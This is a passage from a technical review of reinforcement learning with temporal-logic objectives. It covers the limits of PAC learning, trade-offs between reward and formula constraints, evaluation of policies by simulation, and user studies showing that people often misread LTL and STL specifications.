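observations. For δ = 0.05, that is about 2.3 million when p is one in a million and 2.3 billion when p is one in a billion. Since p can be as small as one likes, no fixed N is enough. Better exploration would not help, because the proof also covers learners that can sample any state and action they choose.

Such a rare transition matters only because the run never ends. With a deadline of 100 steps, the best policy reaches h with probability about 0.0001, so every policy is within about 0.0001 of the best. Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching h, the best policy's expected return is also about 0.0001.

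The same pair of environments also rules out a guarantee for "never reach q". Yang and colleagues extend the result to every other formula that is not finitary by changing the labels on the states. Each such formula has a pattern of labels that gives one verdict if it repeats forever, but however many times it has repeated, what follows can still give the opposite verdict. For G safe the pattern is "safe", and for F goal it is "no goal yet". They put this pattern on the states where the agent waits, so the verdict depends on which way the agent leaves.

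This worst-case result shows that the data alone are not enough to certify that an agent has learned F goal. It does not show that agents usually fail to learn it, and in many environments they learn it quickly.

### Existing algorithms on the same problem

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms, which paired five ways of turning a formula into a reward with three standard reinforcement learning methods. The five included versions by Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues. One test used F h in an environment like those above, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 observations. The other used a grid where the robot often fails to move and can fall into traps. For each setting, they repeated the training to estimate how often it produced a policy within 0.1 of the best.

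This success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of observations increased, but the rise took more observations when p was smaller. Yang and colleagues say that the number of observations needed for a 90% success rate grew exponentially as p fell. However, they reduced p by the same factor at each step, so growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the bound above, would also look exponential from one step to the next. The experiments show that the problem arises at ordinary probabilities, such as one in a hundred, though the theorem covers all algorithms and doesn't depend on them for support.

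### Small errors that reverse the best policy

At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas as a class. Their proof needs only one unlearnable safety formula. Yang and colleagues' proof covers each formula separately, which is how they found exactly which formulas can be learned.

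Alur and colleagues also explain why planning with estimated transition probabilities can fail. In an example of the kind they describe, a robot must stay out of a pit forever. Standing still is certain to be safe, and jumping always lands the robot in the pit. If each estimated probability is off by 0.001, standing still can appear to carry a 0.001 risk of slipping into the pit at every step, and jumping can appear to have a 0.001 chance of reaching a ledge that is permanently safe. Under these estimates, standing still eventually fails with probability 1, so the best policy is to jump at once, which is certain to fail in the real environment. Planning with estimates that are off by 0.001, or by any smaller nonzero amount, can therefore produce the worst possible policy.

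An error of this size does limited harm when there is a deadline. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) prove that if each transition probability is off by at most α, the probability of reaching a given state within T steps falls by at most α times T times the number of states. For 10 states, 50 steps and α = 0.0001, the bound is 0.05. This result is relevant to Zhou and Li's control tasks, which used models built from sampled data and had deadlines of 200 and 66 steps.

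### Knowing something about the environment

The proof with two environments fails if the agent knows a lower bound on p. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01 and a particular one has not appeared in 459 attempts, the agent can conclude with 99% confidence that it is impossible. Several PAC algorithms for temporal formulas rely on such a bound, and others need to know in advance which transitions are possible.

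Perez and colleagues use a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time. This is the number of steps T after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of a memoryless policy has entered a group of states it will never leave and visited each of them twice. The run up to that point shows how it will behave forever. In the example with two environments, T is about 3 million steps when p is one in a million and ε is 0.05.

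Given T, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until a state-action pair has k observations, the algorithm's model treats it as leading to certain success.
2. It computes the best policy for this model and runs it for T steps. The optimistic assumption attracts the policy to pairs that still need observations.
3. It updates the counts and repeats, stopping when the policy can no longer reach an insufficiently observed pair within T steps.

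With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best. k grows with the square of T and the square of the number of states, but its formula contains no transition probabilities.

The amount of data required is still very large. Perez and colleagues tested a small grid in which the agent had to visit two cells again and again while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives a k of about 71 million observations for each state-action pair, which guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best with 90% confidence. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they saw it produce was optimal. In a second example, much smaller values of k were usually enough. They conclude that their bounds are probably looser than necessary.

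Someone who doesn't know T can calculate an upper limit on it from the smallest transition probability. That limit can be extremely pessimistic. With 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it is about 740 billion steps.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) instead assumes a limit L on the expected number of steps to the goal in runs that reach it. The learner can then replace "eventually reach the goal" with "reach it within 2(L + 1)/ε steps", which changes the success probability of a suitable best policy by at most ε/2. If L is 20 and ε is 0.1, the deadline is 420 steps. The new formula is finitary, so an existing PAC algorithm can learn it. The limit L is probably the easiest of these assumptions for a designer to judge, since people often know roughly how long a task should take.

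Some proofs in this area contained errors. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) rewrites a 2014 paper that used the smallest transition probability to obtain PAC guarantees. One result in the original stated that the algorithm eventually follows an ε-optimal policy, but a counterexample shows that it might never do so. The proof also applied a bound for independent events to dependent events. The older work on which the 2014 algorithm was based contains similar errors. The rewrite corrects the statement and gives new proofs.

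### Optimal in the end, at an unknown time

Another response is to drop the requirement of a fixed number of observations. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could learn every LTL formula in the limit without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. The earlier conversions of formulas to rewards did not settle this, because each has a parameter whose correct value depends on those probabilities. Shao also says it is unclear how to choose such parameters in practice.

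Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, answered the question by translating formulas into long-run average rewards. This requires rewards that depend on more than the current transition. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever gets the same average as a car that never visits, because a finite number of steps does not affect the average over an infinite run. A reward machine solves this by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

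For a general formula, the machine gives reward when the run stays inside a group of product states where it will satisfy the formula forever. These groups depend on which transitions are possible, which is unknown at first, so the machine records each observed transition and revises the groups whenever a new transition appears. Recording transitions can make the machine exponentially large, but any policy that maximises its average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

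To learn such a policy, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with an existing PAC algorithm. Stage k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage onwards, every learned policy is optimal, but the theorem gives no way to tell when that stage has been reached.

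Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, obtain a similar result for reaching a goal without rewards. Their algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability and halves the guess at each stage, along with the tolerance and the failure probability. If the true value is one in a million, the guess falls below it at stage 20, and every stage from then on has a PAC guarantee. Once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. On standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly.

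The 2024 theorem already covers convergence of the policies themselves, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as convergence in value only. Their analysis adds an account of which features of the environment determine how long learning takes, but it still does not tell the user when to stop. A user who does not know the smallest probability cannot distinguish stage 20 from stage 10, when the guess is still about a thousand times too high.

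Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure performance during learning by regret. The regret after K episodes is the sum, over those episodes, of the gap between the best satisfaction probability and that of the policy used. They prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of K, so the average gap tends to zero. The bound holds after any finite number of episodes, so a user can stop once the average is small enough. However, the algorithm needs to know the smallest transition probability.

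A low average shortfall can conceal bad policies. Suppose a learner uses a policy that always fails in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a perfect policy in all the others. After a million episodes, it has failed 1,000 times and its average shortfall is 0.001, but the failures never stop. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For five states, two actions and a smallest probability of 0.1, the bound on the average shortfall drops below 0.1 only after more than 10¹⁶ episodes, if the episodes are as long as the theory allows. In a grid world, the algorithm learned in fewer episodes than Perez and colleagues' method did.

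### Objectives that finite data can learn

A designer can also change the objective. In 2023, Yang and colleagues gave a general sufficient condition for an objective to be PAC-learnable: for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward meets this condition. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, two runs that agree for the first 44 steps differ in return by at most 0.1. F goal does not meet it, because two runs can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1.

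Reward machines with discounting, geometric LTL, and Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors also pass the test. But the guarantee applies to the modified objective, not to the original formula.

### Judging a fixed policy

Learning a near-optimal policy requires comparing it with every alternative, including actions that the agent has hardly tried. Measuring the satisfaction probability of one finished policy is much easier, at least for a formula with a deadline. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 runs are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence (see the first section).

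This bound doesn't depend on the number of states or the transition probabilities, because each run contributes only a yes or a no. It doesn't depend on the deadline either, so a longer deadline lengthens the runs without requiring more of them. With a 50-step deadline, 738 runs take at most 36,900 steps, compared with the 71 million observations per state-action pair in Perez and colleagues' grid.

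The runs must be independent, and the policy must not change in response to them. Someone who tests 100 policies and keeps the best one is likely to pick a policy that was partly lucky. Making all 100 estimates accurate to within 0.05 at once, with 95% confidence, takes 1,659 runs of each policy.

An error of 0.05 is also too large if failures must be very rare. A test without any failures gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality does. If all 738 runs succeed, one can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 0.4%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure.

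Without a deadline, some runs may still be undecided when the test stops. The table shows what a finite run can settle if nothing else is known about the environment.

| Formula | Can a finite run prove success? | Can a finite run prove failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal within 50 steps | yes | yes |
| F goal | yes, by reaching the goal | no |
| G safe | no | yes, by becoming unsafe |
| G F goal | no | no |

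Knowing that some states are final helps. In the key-and-door task, reaching either the door or the pit ends the run, so under the best policy the outcome of every run is known within three moves, even though the formula has no deadline.

Counting undecided runs first as failures and then as successes gives lower and upper bounds on the share of runs that would eventually succeed. Suppose a robot must reach a goal without touching an obstacle. Out of 738 runs, 600 reach the goal, 100 hit an obstacle and 38 are undecided, so the share is between 0.81 and 0.86. Allowing for sampling error, the satisfaction probability is between about 0.76 and 0.91 with 95% confidence.

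For G safe, the upper end of such a range can be badly misleading. Suppose the formula is "never reach q" and a policy always chooses action 2 in the environment above, where that action leads to q with probability one in a million. In 738 runs of 1,000 steps each, the expected number that reach q is 0.74, so a typical test shows no failures or only one. The true satisfaction probability is 0. The test gives good evidence that the policy is very likely to avoid q for 1,000 steps, but no evidence about "never".

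Longer runs solve this only if one knows how long they need to be. Perez and colleagues show that runs as long as the recurrence time add an error of at most ε to the sampling error. They also quote earlier work on checking LTL by simulation, which found that "some information about the Markov chain is necessary for providing statistical guarantees". So for formulas without a deadline, even evaluating a fixed policy requires information about the Markov chain that one cannot get from the runs.

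### Policies trained on inferred rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning usually produces a discounted reward, and a PAC algorithm can guarantee a policy that nearly maximises it. This guarantee does not extend to the temporal logic formula, even when the reward is derived from that formula. Alur and colleagues proved that no conversion of safety or reachability formulas into discounted rewards ensures that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the formula. An inferred reward may also misrepresent the task.

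Simulation tests avoid both problems because they don't use the reward. The designer fixes the policy, states the formula with a deadline, and counts successes in new runs. Zhou and Li's 5,000 simulator runs would have been enough to estimate each policy's risk to within about 0.02, with 95% confidence.

The deadline should reflect how the agent will be used. If a robot works in shifts of 10,000 steps, a test of 200 steps is weak evidence that it will get through a shift safely. The result also holds only for the simulator. If the real environment has a rare transition that the simulator lacks, no number of simulated runs will reveal it, and a modest set of demonstrations probably won't contain it either.

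A test of this kind measures how well the policy does, but not how much better another policy could do. In the key-and-door task, a score of 0.70 might look mediocre, but no policy can score above 0.729. Finding that limit requires the transition probabilities or a learning algorithm with its own guarantee.

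## Weights, thresholds and priorities between reward and formula

A test can show how often a policy satisfies its formula, but the designer must still decide how much reward to give up for a higher probability of satisfying it. For example, a robot that keeps off gravel may have to drive further. Building the formula into the reward is the simplest approach, because the agent then has a single number to maximise, but it works only for some tasks, and only if the agent's state includes its progress on the task.

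### Tasks that no reward on states can express

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states, has the same two actions in each, and must use a different action in each state. Two policies do this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that no reward on states and actions makes exactly these two policies optimal. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Any combination of optimal actions is also optimal, so using the same action in both states would be optimal too, which the task forbids. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that may pick any direction but must then keep to it.

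Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks of this kind in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. Solving a linear program either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

These results concern memoryless policies. Tasks that require memory are harder still. In the key-and-door task, every deterministic memoryless policy scores 0. Yet for any discounted reward on cells and actions, at least one of these policies is optimal, so an agent can maximise the reward without ever completing the task.

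The product MDP solves this problem for co-safe formulas because its states record progress on the task. An undiscounted reward of 1 for entering an accepting state makes the expected return equal the satisfaction probability, so the reward ranks all policies correctly. A similar reward works for the robot that must keep to one direction. The automaton records the first direction, and the robot receives a single penalty of 1 if it ever changes direction.

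Long-run average rewards can still rank policies wrongly, as Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) show in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*. A computer can send a packet by two routes. On the first, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals it with probability p, and otherwise it arrives unread. If the designer sets a recurring cost R for the state "received" and S for the state "stolen", the average costs are R for the first route and pS + (1 − p)R for the second. The second route is safer, but it has the lower average cost only if R exceeds S, so the designer would have to make receiving a packet cost more than losing it. The formula G safe ranks the routes correctly, with satisfaction probabilities of 0 for the first and 1 − p for the second.

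### Tasks that a formula cannot express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and found that LTL and ordinary rewards can each express rankings of policies that the other cannot.

In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, which either satisfies the formula or violates it. An LTL formula therefore can't rank three such policies from best to worst. It can separate routes that reach the goal from routes that don't, but it can't also rank the successful ones by energy use, as a reward can.

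Discounted rewards have the opposite weakness. The probability of satisfying G safe falls from 1 to 0 as soon as the policy takes even a tiny fixed risk at every step, as with the slipping robot earlier. No discounted reward reproduces this drop, even with a reward machine, because a tiny change in the policy changes the expected return only slightly.

Some requirements cannot be expressed as either a reward or an LTL formula. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses one such requirement, that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. LTL cannot express this because a formula is evaluated only on what the agent actually does, and the requirement concerns what it could do.

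### Three rules and two routes

Using a formula together with a reward combines their strengths, but the designer then needs a rule for trading one against the other. Let R be a policy's expected return and V its satisfaction probability. There are three common rules:

- **Weighted sum:** maximise R + w·V.
- **Threshold:** maximise R among the policies for which V is at least λ.
- **Strict priority:** maximise R among the policies with the highest possible V.

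Wen and colleagues used a fixed weight in 2017, Zhou and Li a weight that the program adjusts, and Djeumou and colleagues a threshold.

Suppose a robot can take a short route, with a return of 10 and a 0.90 probability of satisfying the formula, or a long route, with a return of 6 and a probability of 0.99. Under the weighted sum, the long route is better if 6 + 0.99w is greater than 10 + 0.90w, that is, when w exceeds 4 / 0.09, or about 44.4. At w = 100, an increase of one percentage point in the probability of satisfaction makes up for the loss of one unit of return.

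With a threshold of 0.95, the short route's satisfaction probability is too low, and the long route's is higher than it needs to be. The robot does best by choosing between them at random before it sets out. If it takes the short route with probability q, its satisfaction probability is 0.99 − 0.09q, which is at least 0.95 as long as q is at most 4/9. At q = 4/9, the expected return is about 7.78.

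This mixture meets the threshold only on average. In four runs out of nine, the robot takes a route that succeeds with probability 0.90. If every run must succeed with probability at least 0.95, the designer has to rule out random choices between routes, and the robot must take the long route, which has a return of 6.

No weight makes the mixture the single best choice, because its weighted score always lies between those of the two routes, and at w = 44.4 all three tie. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that a single discounted reward can rank policies in the same way as a combination of several rewards only if that combination amounts to a weighted sum. Thresholds and strict priority do not amount to weighted sums, except in trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the best one first,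 because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy.

Strict priority always leads to the long route, however large the difference in return. If a third route had a probability of 0.9901 and a return of −1,000, the robot would have to take it. Such small differences are also hard to measure, since estimating a satisfaction probability to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence takes about 184 million runs. A designer can avoid both problems by accepting any route within, say, 0.01 of the best probability, which turns strict priority into a threshold.

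### When the reward's scale is arbitrary

Demonstrations of optimal behaviour leave the scale of the inferred reward open, but rescaling it can change the result of the weighted sum:

| Rule | Returns 10 and 6 | Returns 100 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 100 | long route | short route |
| Threshold, λ = 0.95 | short route with probability 4/9 | short route with probability 4/9 |
| Strict priority | long route | long route |

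With the larger returns, w must exceed 444 for the long route to score higher. Setting an amount of reward per percentage point makes sense if the reward is measured in money or minutes, but not if its units are an arbitrary result of the inference method.

Some methods fix the scale, but not in a way that helps to choose w. Feature matching limits the length of the weight vector, which is only a convention. Maximum-likelihood IRL infers larger rewards from more consistent demonstrators, so at a fixed w, the formula counts for less when the demonstrator is more consistent. The 2017 grid method avoids this because its w weighs V against the likelihood of the demonstrations, not the return. However, the log-likelihood grows with the amount of data, so w must roughly double when the number of demonstrations doubles.

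A threshold also becomes sensitive to scale if the algorithm enforces it with a fixed penalty. Djeumou and colleagues' 2021 experiments used a penalty of 10 times the shortfall. With that penalty, the robot would take the short route every time, since 10 − 0.5 is still more than 7.78. The penalty would have to be more than 44.4 times the shortfall to enforce the threshold.

Even a properly enforced threshold protects only against rescaling of the reward. If the robot optimizes another reward that explains the demonstrations equally well but gives the long route the higher return, it will take the long route every time.

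### Strict priority with a simulator

Voloshin and colleagues developed an algorithm for strict priority that minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. It needs a simulator that can try any action in any state, and a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Sample every action in every state often enough to learn which transitions are possible.
2. Find the groups of product states in which the agent can stay for ever while visiting accepting states again and again.
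3. Find the policy with the lowest average cost in each group.
4. Find the cheapest way to reach these groups, with such a high cost for never reaching one that success comes first.

With high probability, the resulting policy is within a chosen tolerance of both the highest satisfaction probability and the lowest cost.

Step 3 reveals a loophole in formulas without deadlines. Suppose a robot can repeat a two-step loop that costs 4 per step but misses the accepting state, or a three-step loop that visits it and costs 6 per step on average. If the robot randomly takes the longer loop once in a thousand times, it visits the accepting state infinitely often with probability 1, and its average cost is 4.003. Taking the longer loop once in a million times lowers the average further. No policy is best, because the robot can always reduce its cost by doing the task less often. Voloshin and colleagues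 acknowledge that a robot told to keep walking between an office and a coffee room might take exponentially long to complete one round. They suggest adding time limits to the formula or a cost that favours quick rounds.

In one experiment, a Pacman agent had to collect food and avoid a ghost. The algorithm's probability of satisfying the formula approached 1 much faster than an earlier Q-learning method's. It found a good policy after about 11 samples per state-action pair, although the theoretical requirement is about 350 for the first step alone. But the costs did not favor any ghost-avoiding policy over another, so the experiment mainly tested whether the agent satisfied the formula, not how well it reduced cost.

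*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* also gives the formula strict priority, but without a simulator. The agent learns during one uninterrupted run, in an environment where it can reach any state from any other. The method works only for formulas that no finite beginning of a run can violate, which excludes G not obstacle. It can handle F G not obstacle, but that formula allows any finite number of collisions.

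### Learning with a weighted sum

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) returns to the weighted sum for continuous environments, where a program can't list the states. Its formula term replaces the satisfaction probability with a reward for each visit to an accepting state, discounted by the number of earlier visits rather than by the time taken.

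They proved that a large enough weight gives the same result as strict priority, provided that the best policies for the formula beat all others by some minimum gap. If the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, it is enough that

w > (r_max − r_min) / (gap · (1 − γ))

For rewards between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.09 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,111, and it rises tenfold if the rewards do. The assumption of a gap fails if the agent can choose at random between two routes, since a robot that takes the worse route once in a million runs falls only slightly short of the best. In the two-route example, however, any weight above 44.4 still works with random choices.

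In practice, the gap is usually unknown, and Shah and colleagues have no systematic way to choose the weight beyond trying several values. In their first test environment, an agent had to visit red, green and yellow regions again and again without entering a blue one, while small bonus regions gave extra reward. The number of visits to the accepting state shows how many rounds the agent completed:

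| Weight w | Rounds completed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

The change between 200 and 300 is abrupt, like the switch between routes at w = 44.4. A designer who tried only the two lower weights might conclude that the agent could not learn the task.

Even a large weight does not help an agent that never completes a round during training. The paper's method, cycle experience replay (CyclER), gives partial credit. It lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state. After each attempt, it finds the path on which the agent made the most progress and rewards each completed step. For example, an agent that visits red and then green gets a third of the full reward for each.

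Shah and colleagues compared CyclER with an earlier method that rewards only visits to accepting states, using the best weight they could find for each. The other two environments were simulated robot tasks, one with coloured zones and one with buttons to press.

| Environment | Rounds, CyclER | Reward, CyclER | Rounds, earlier method | Reward, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions | 2.0 | 45.3 | 0 | 103.4 |
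| Zones | 1.8 | −27.8 | 0 | −3.8 |
| Buttons | 2.6 | 30.4 | 0 | 118.8 |

The earlier method earned more reward in all three environments but completed no rounds, so choosing by reward alone would have picked the wrong agent each time. The reward was still useful as a secondary aim. In the first environment, a CyclER agent trained without the reward completed 2.2 rounds but earned only 27.4. As in the other tasks without an end, the number of rounds completed does not measure the satisfaction probability.

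### Separating safety from progress

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) splits the formula into a constraint and a reward. The learner must avoid conditions that would make success impossible, and it earns reward for reaching the goals. There is no reward separate from the formula, so the experiments test how well a learner can obey a constraint, not how it trades off the formula against other aims.

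At each stage of the task, the automaton shows which events would lead to permanent failure. One neural network predicts the worst safety margin over the rest of the run, and another predicts the reward. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted worst margin is positive. To learn from failed attempts, it also treats the place it reached as if that had been the goal.

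The tests used three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. With the new method, they reached a goal without entering an unsafe region in 100%, 95% and 85% of runs, respectively. The two earlier methods tested never exceeded 15% on this task, although one penalized every unsafe step by 1,000 during training. On some tasks without a safety condition, that method matched or beat the new one.

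When Manganaris and colleagues constrained the more usual sum of safety costs instead of the worst margin, average success on tasks with safety conditions fell from 75% to 5%. Another policy controlled a robot arm that had to reach three places in a cabinet without hitting the walls or table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and also worked on a real arm, but 16 successes rule out only failure rates above about 17% with 95% confidence.

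The constraint is also weaker than a threshold on the satisfaction probability, because it requires only that the expected worst margin be positive. For example, a policy with a worst margin of 1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40% has an expected worst margin of 0.2, so it meets the constraint even though 40% of its runs are unsafe. In an environment with chance events, the designer still has to measure the satisfaction probability.

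### When demonstrations and formula conflict

A demonstration can violate the formula by chance, even if the demonstrator's choices are consistent with it. Someone who always takes the long route in the earlier example has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs. The chance of five or more failures in 50 runs is about 0.015% on the long route, but five is the expected number on the short route. The designer should therefore check which route the demonstrator chose as well as whether the run succeeded.

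If the demonstrator consistently takes the short route, the right response depends on why. If the demonstrator is careless or doesn't know about the danger, the formula should take priority. But the demonstrator may know the risks and consider 0.90 good enough, which is evidence that the designer set the threshold too high. The formula may also be wrong, especially if a program inferred it. One example is the rule that the fork must come before the spoon, which people broke while setting the table correctly. No combination rule can distinguish these cases, so someone has to ask the demonstrator or examine the formula.

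The rules differ in how far demonstrations can override the formula. With a weighted sum like that of the 2017 method, enough demonstrations will outweigh the formula. A threshold limits how far the learner can follow them. If λ is 0.95, the learner can take the short route at most 4/9 of the time, however many demonstrations favour it. Under strict priority, demonstrations can only decide between policies that score equally well on the formula.

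A penalty for missing the threshold is especially risky while the learner is still inferring the reward. If the demonstrator always takes the short route, a learner that meets the threshold can never match the demonstrator's behavior. A method like Djeumou and colleagues', which adjusts the reward to reduce the difference between the two, will therefore keep raising the short route's reward. With a penalty of 10 times the shortfall, the learner will stop meeting the threshold once the short route's return exceeds the long route's by more than 0.9.

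### When no policy meets the threshold

No policy can meet a threshold of 0.95 in the key-and-door task, where the highest possible satisfaction probability is 0.729. The weighted sum and strict priority still produce a policy, but the result doesn't show the designer that the probability is low. The threshold rule has no solution unless the designer defines one for this case, as Skalse and Abate do. Their definition ranks policies below the threshold by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it by reward. In the key-and-door task, it selects the policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.729.

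That is sensible if a failed attempt does little harm. If the pit would destroy an expensive robot, it might be better not to start, but the task formula gives a robot that stays at home a score of 0. The designer can express this preference by setting a threshold on the probability of avoiding the pit and separately rewarding the robot for reaching the door with the key. A robot that can't do the task safely enough then stays where it is, if that is safe.

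If the transition probabilities are known, a model checker can find the highest possible satisfaction probability before training begins. If that probability is below the threshold, the designer can lower the threshold or change the task. An agent that learns by trial and error may miss the threshold because it needs more training. For a formula with a deadline, a PAC algorithm can show whether more training could help. If it returns a policy that is within 0.02 of the best, and that policy's satisfaction probability is 0.90, then no policy can exceed 0.92, so more training will not meet a threshold of 0.95.

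## Wrong formulas and wrong labels, 2022 to 2026

A policy can meet a satisfaction threshold of 0.95 and still not do what the user wanted, because the formula may not express what the user meant or the labels may be wrong. Researchers mostly assumed that formulas expressed what users meant until 2022, when they began to test this assumption on people.

### How people misread formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, became interested in the question after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the listeners knew LTL. Over the next two years, Greenman and colleagues ran four surveys. The first, with 90 students, helped them to find revealing questions. The other three used these questions to measure how often people went wrong:

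| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

The researchers had all used or studied LTL before, but they still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong, and a success criterion depends on the formula being written correctly.

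The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out G, the "always" operator. Suppose a car must stop at the next step whenever it meets a pedestrian. The formula is G (pedestrian → X stopped). Without the G, it applies only to the first step of the run. If every run starts on an empty road, every run satisfies the shorter formula, so every policy scores 1, including one that never stops for pedestrians.

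Another mistake concerned F. One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, though not necessarily the first. A typical wrong answer was

F (red and X G not red)

People who write this formula seem to assume that F refers to the first time the light is on, but it can refer to any time the light is on. A light that flashes ten times and then stays off therefore satisfies the formula. A correct version is (not red) U (red and X G not red). Fifteen students and several researchers made errors of this kind, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. When the rule is that a robot may enter a room only once, the wrong formula allows any number of visits as long as there is a last one.

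Nine of the 11 students in the final survey also read "until" in its weak sense, in which the second part never has to happen.

Some people wrote (G red) U (not red), which Greenman and colleagues wrongly call unsatisfiable. Any run in which the light is off at the start satisfies it, because "until" lets the second part hold immediately.

The error rates might be lower in practice. The participants had no model checker to test their formulas with, and 18 of the students' answers in 2021 were right under another reasonable reading of the English. For example, some students took "blue will turn on" to mean that blue must be off first. That kind of ambiguity also occurs outside surveys, though.

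### Checking a formula by reading it

Papers on inferring formulas from data often assume that someone who can't write a formula can still check one. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret temporal logic specifications. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a signal temporal logic specification for the blue team's movements. Participants judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer yes, no because some such plan loses, or no because no plan satisfies the specification.

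Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but always answering yes would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

The participants tended to answer yes. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop there. This bias is a problem when checking a success criterion, because the dangerous kind of error is a formula that accepts failures.

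Neither translating the symbols into English nor drawing the specification as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Two groups had to draw paths before answering. Answering "valid" required three paths that satisfied the formula and won the game, and answering "invalid" required one that satisfied the formula and lost. One of these groups also learned whether its paths really satisfied the formula. A third group answered without drawing paths.

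The groups that drew paths scored 66% without feedback and 67% with it, and the third group scored 62%. The differences are not significant, although drawing the paths roughly doubled the time people took. The study had 55 participants, and the averages exclude eight who gave up. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the scores aren't comparable with the 45% in the earlier study. In the group that drew paths without feedback, 34% of the paths did not satisfy the formula they were meant to illustrate.

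Three winning paths prove very little about a formula, since a single losing path is enough to show that it is inadequate. One participant looked for a losing path by imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and asking whether the formula would prevent it. A program can search for such paths more thoroughly than a person. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people a varied set of runs that only just satisfy the formula and let them judge whether each is acceptable.

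### Templates and examples

One way to avoid errors in a formula is to start from a template. Greenman and colleagues mention several collections of templates, including one for robot missions that draws on hundreds of requirements written in ordinary language. A user might choose "visit these places in strict order" and fill in the places. Because the template already contains the right operators, it should prevent a missing G or a misplaced F. The user still has to choose the right template, and Greenman and colleagues did not test how much templates help.

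Better notation can also prevent some errors. The students used Alloy, a modelling tool in which the X operator was written "after". Some students wrote "red after (not red)", as if "after" joined two clauses as it does in English. Alloy treated the space before "after" as "and", so it accepted the formula without a warning. Its developers have agreed to change this.

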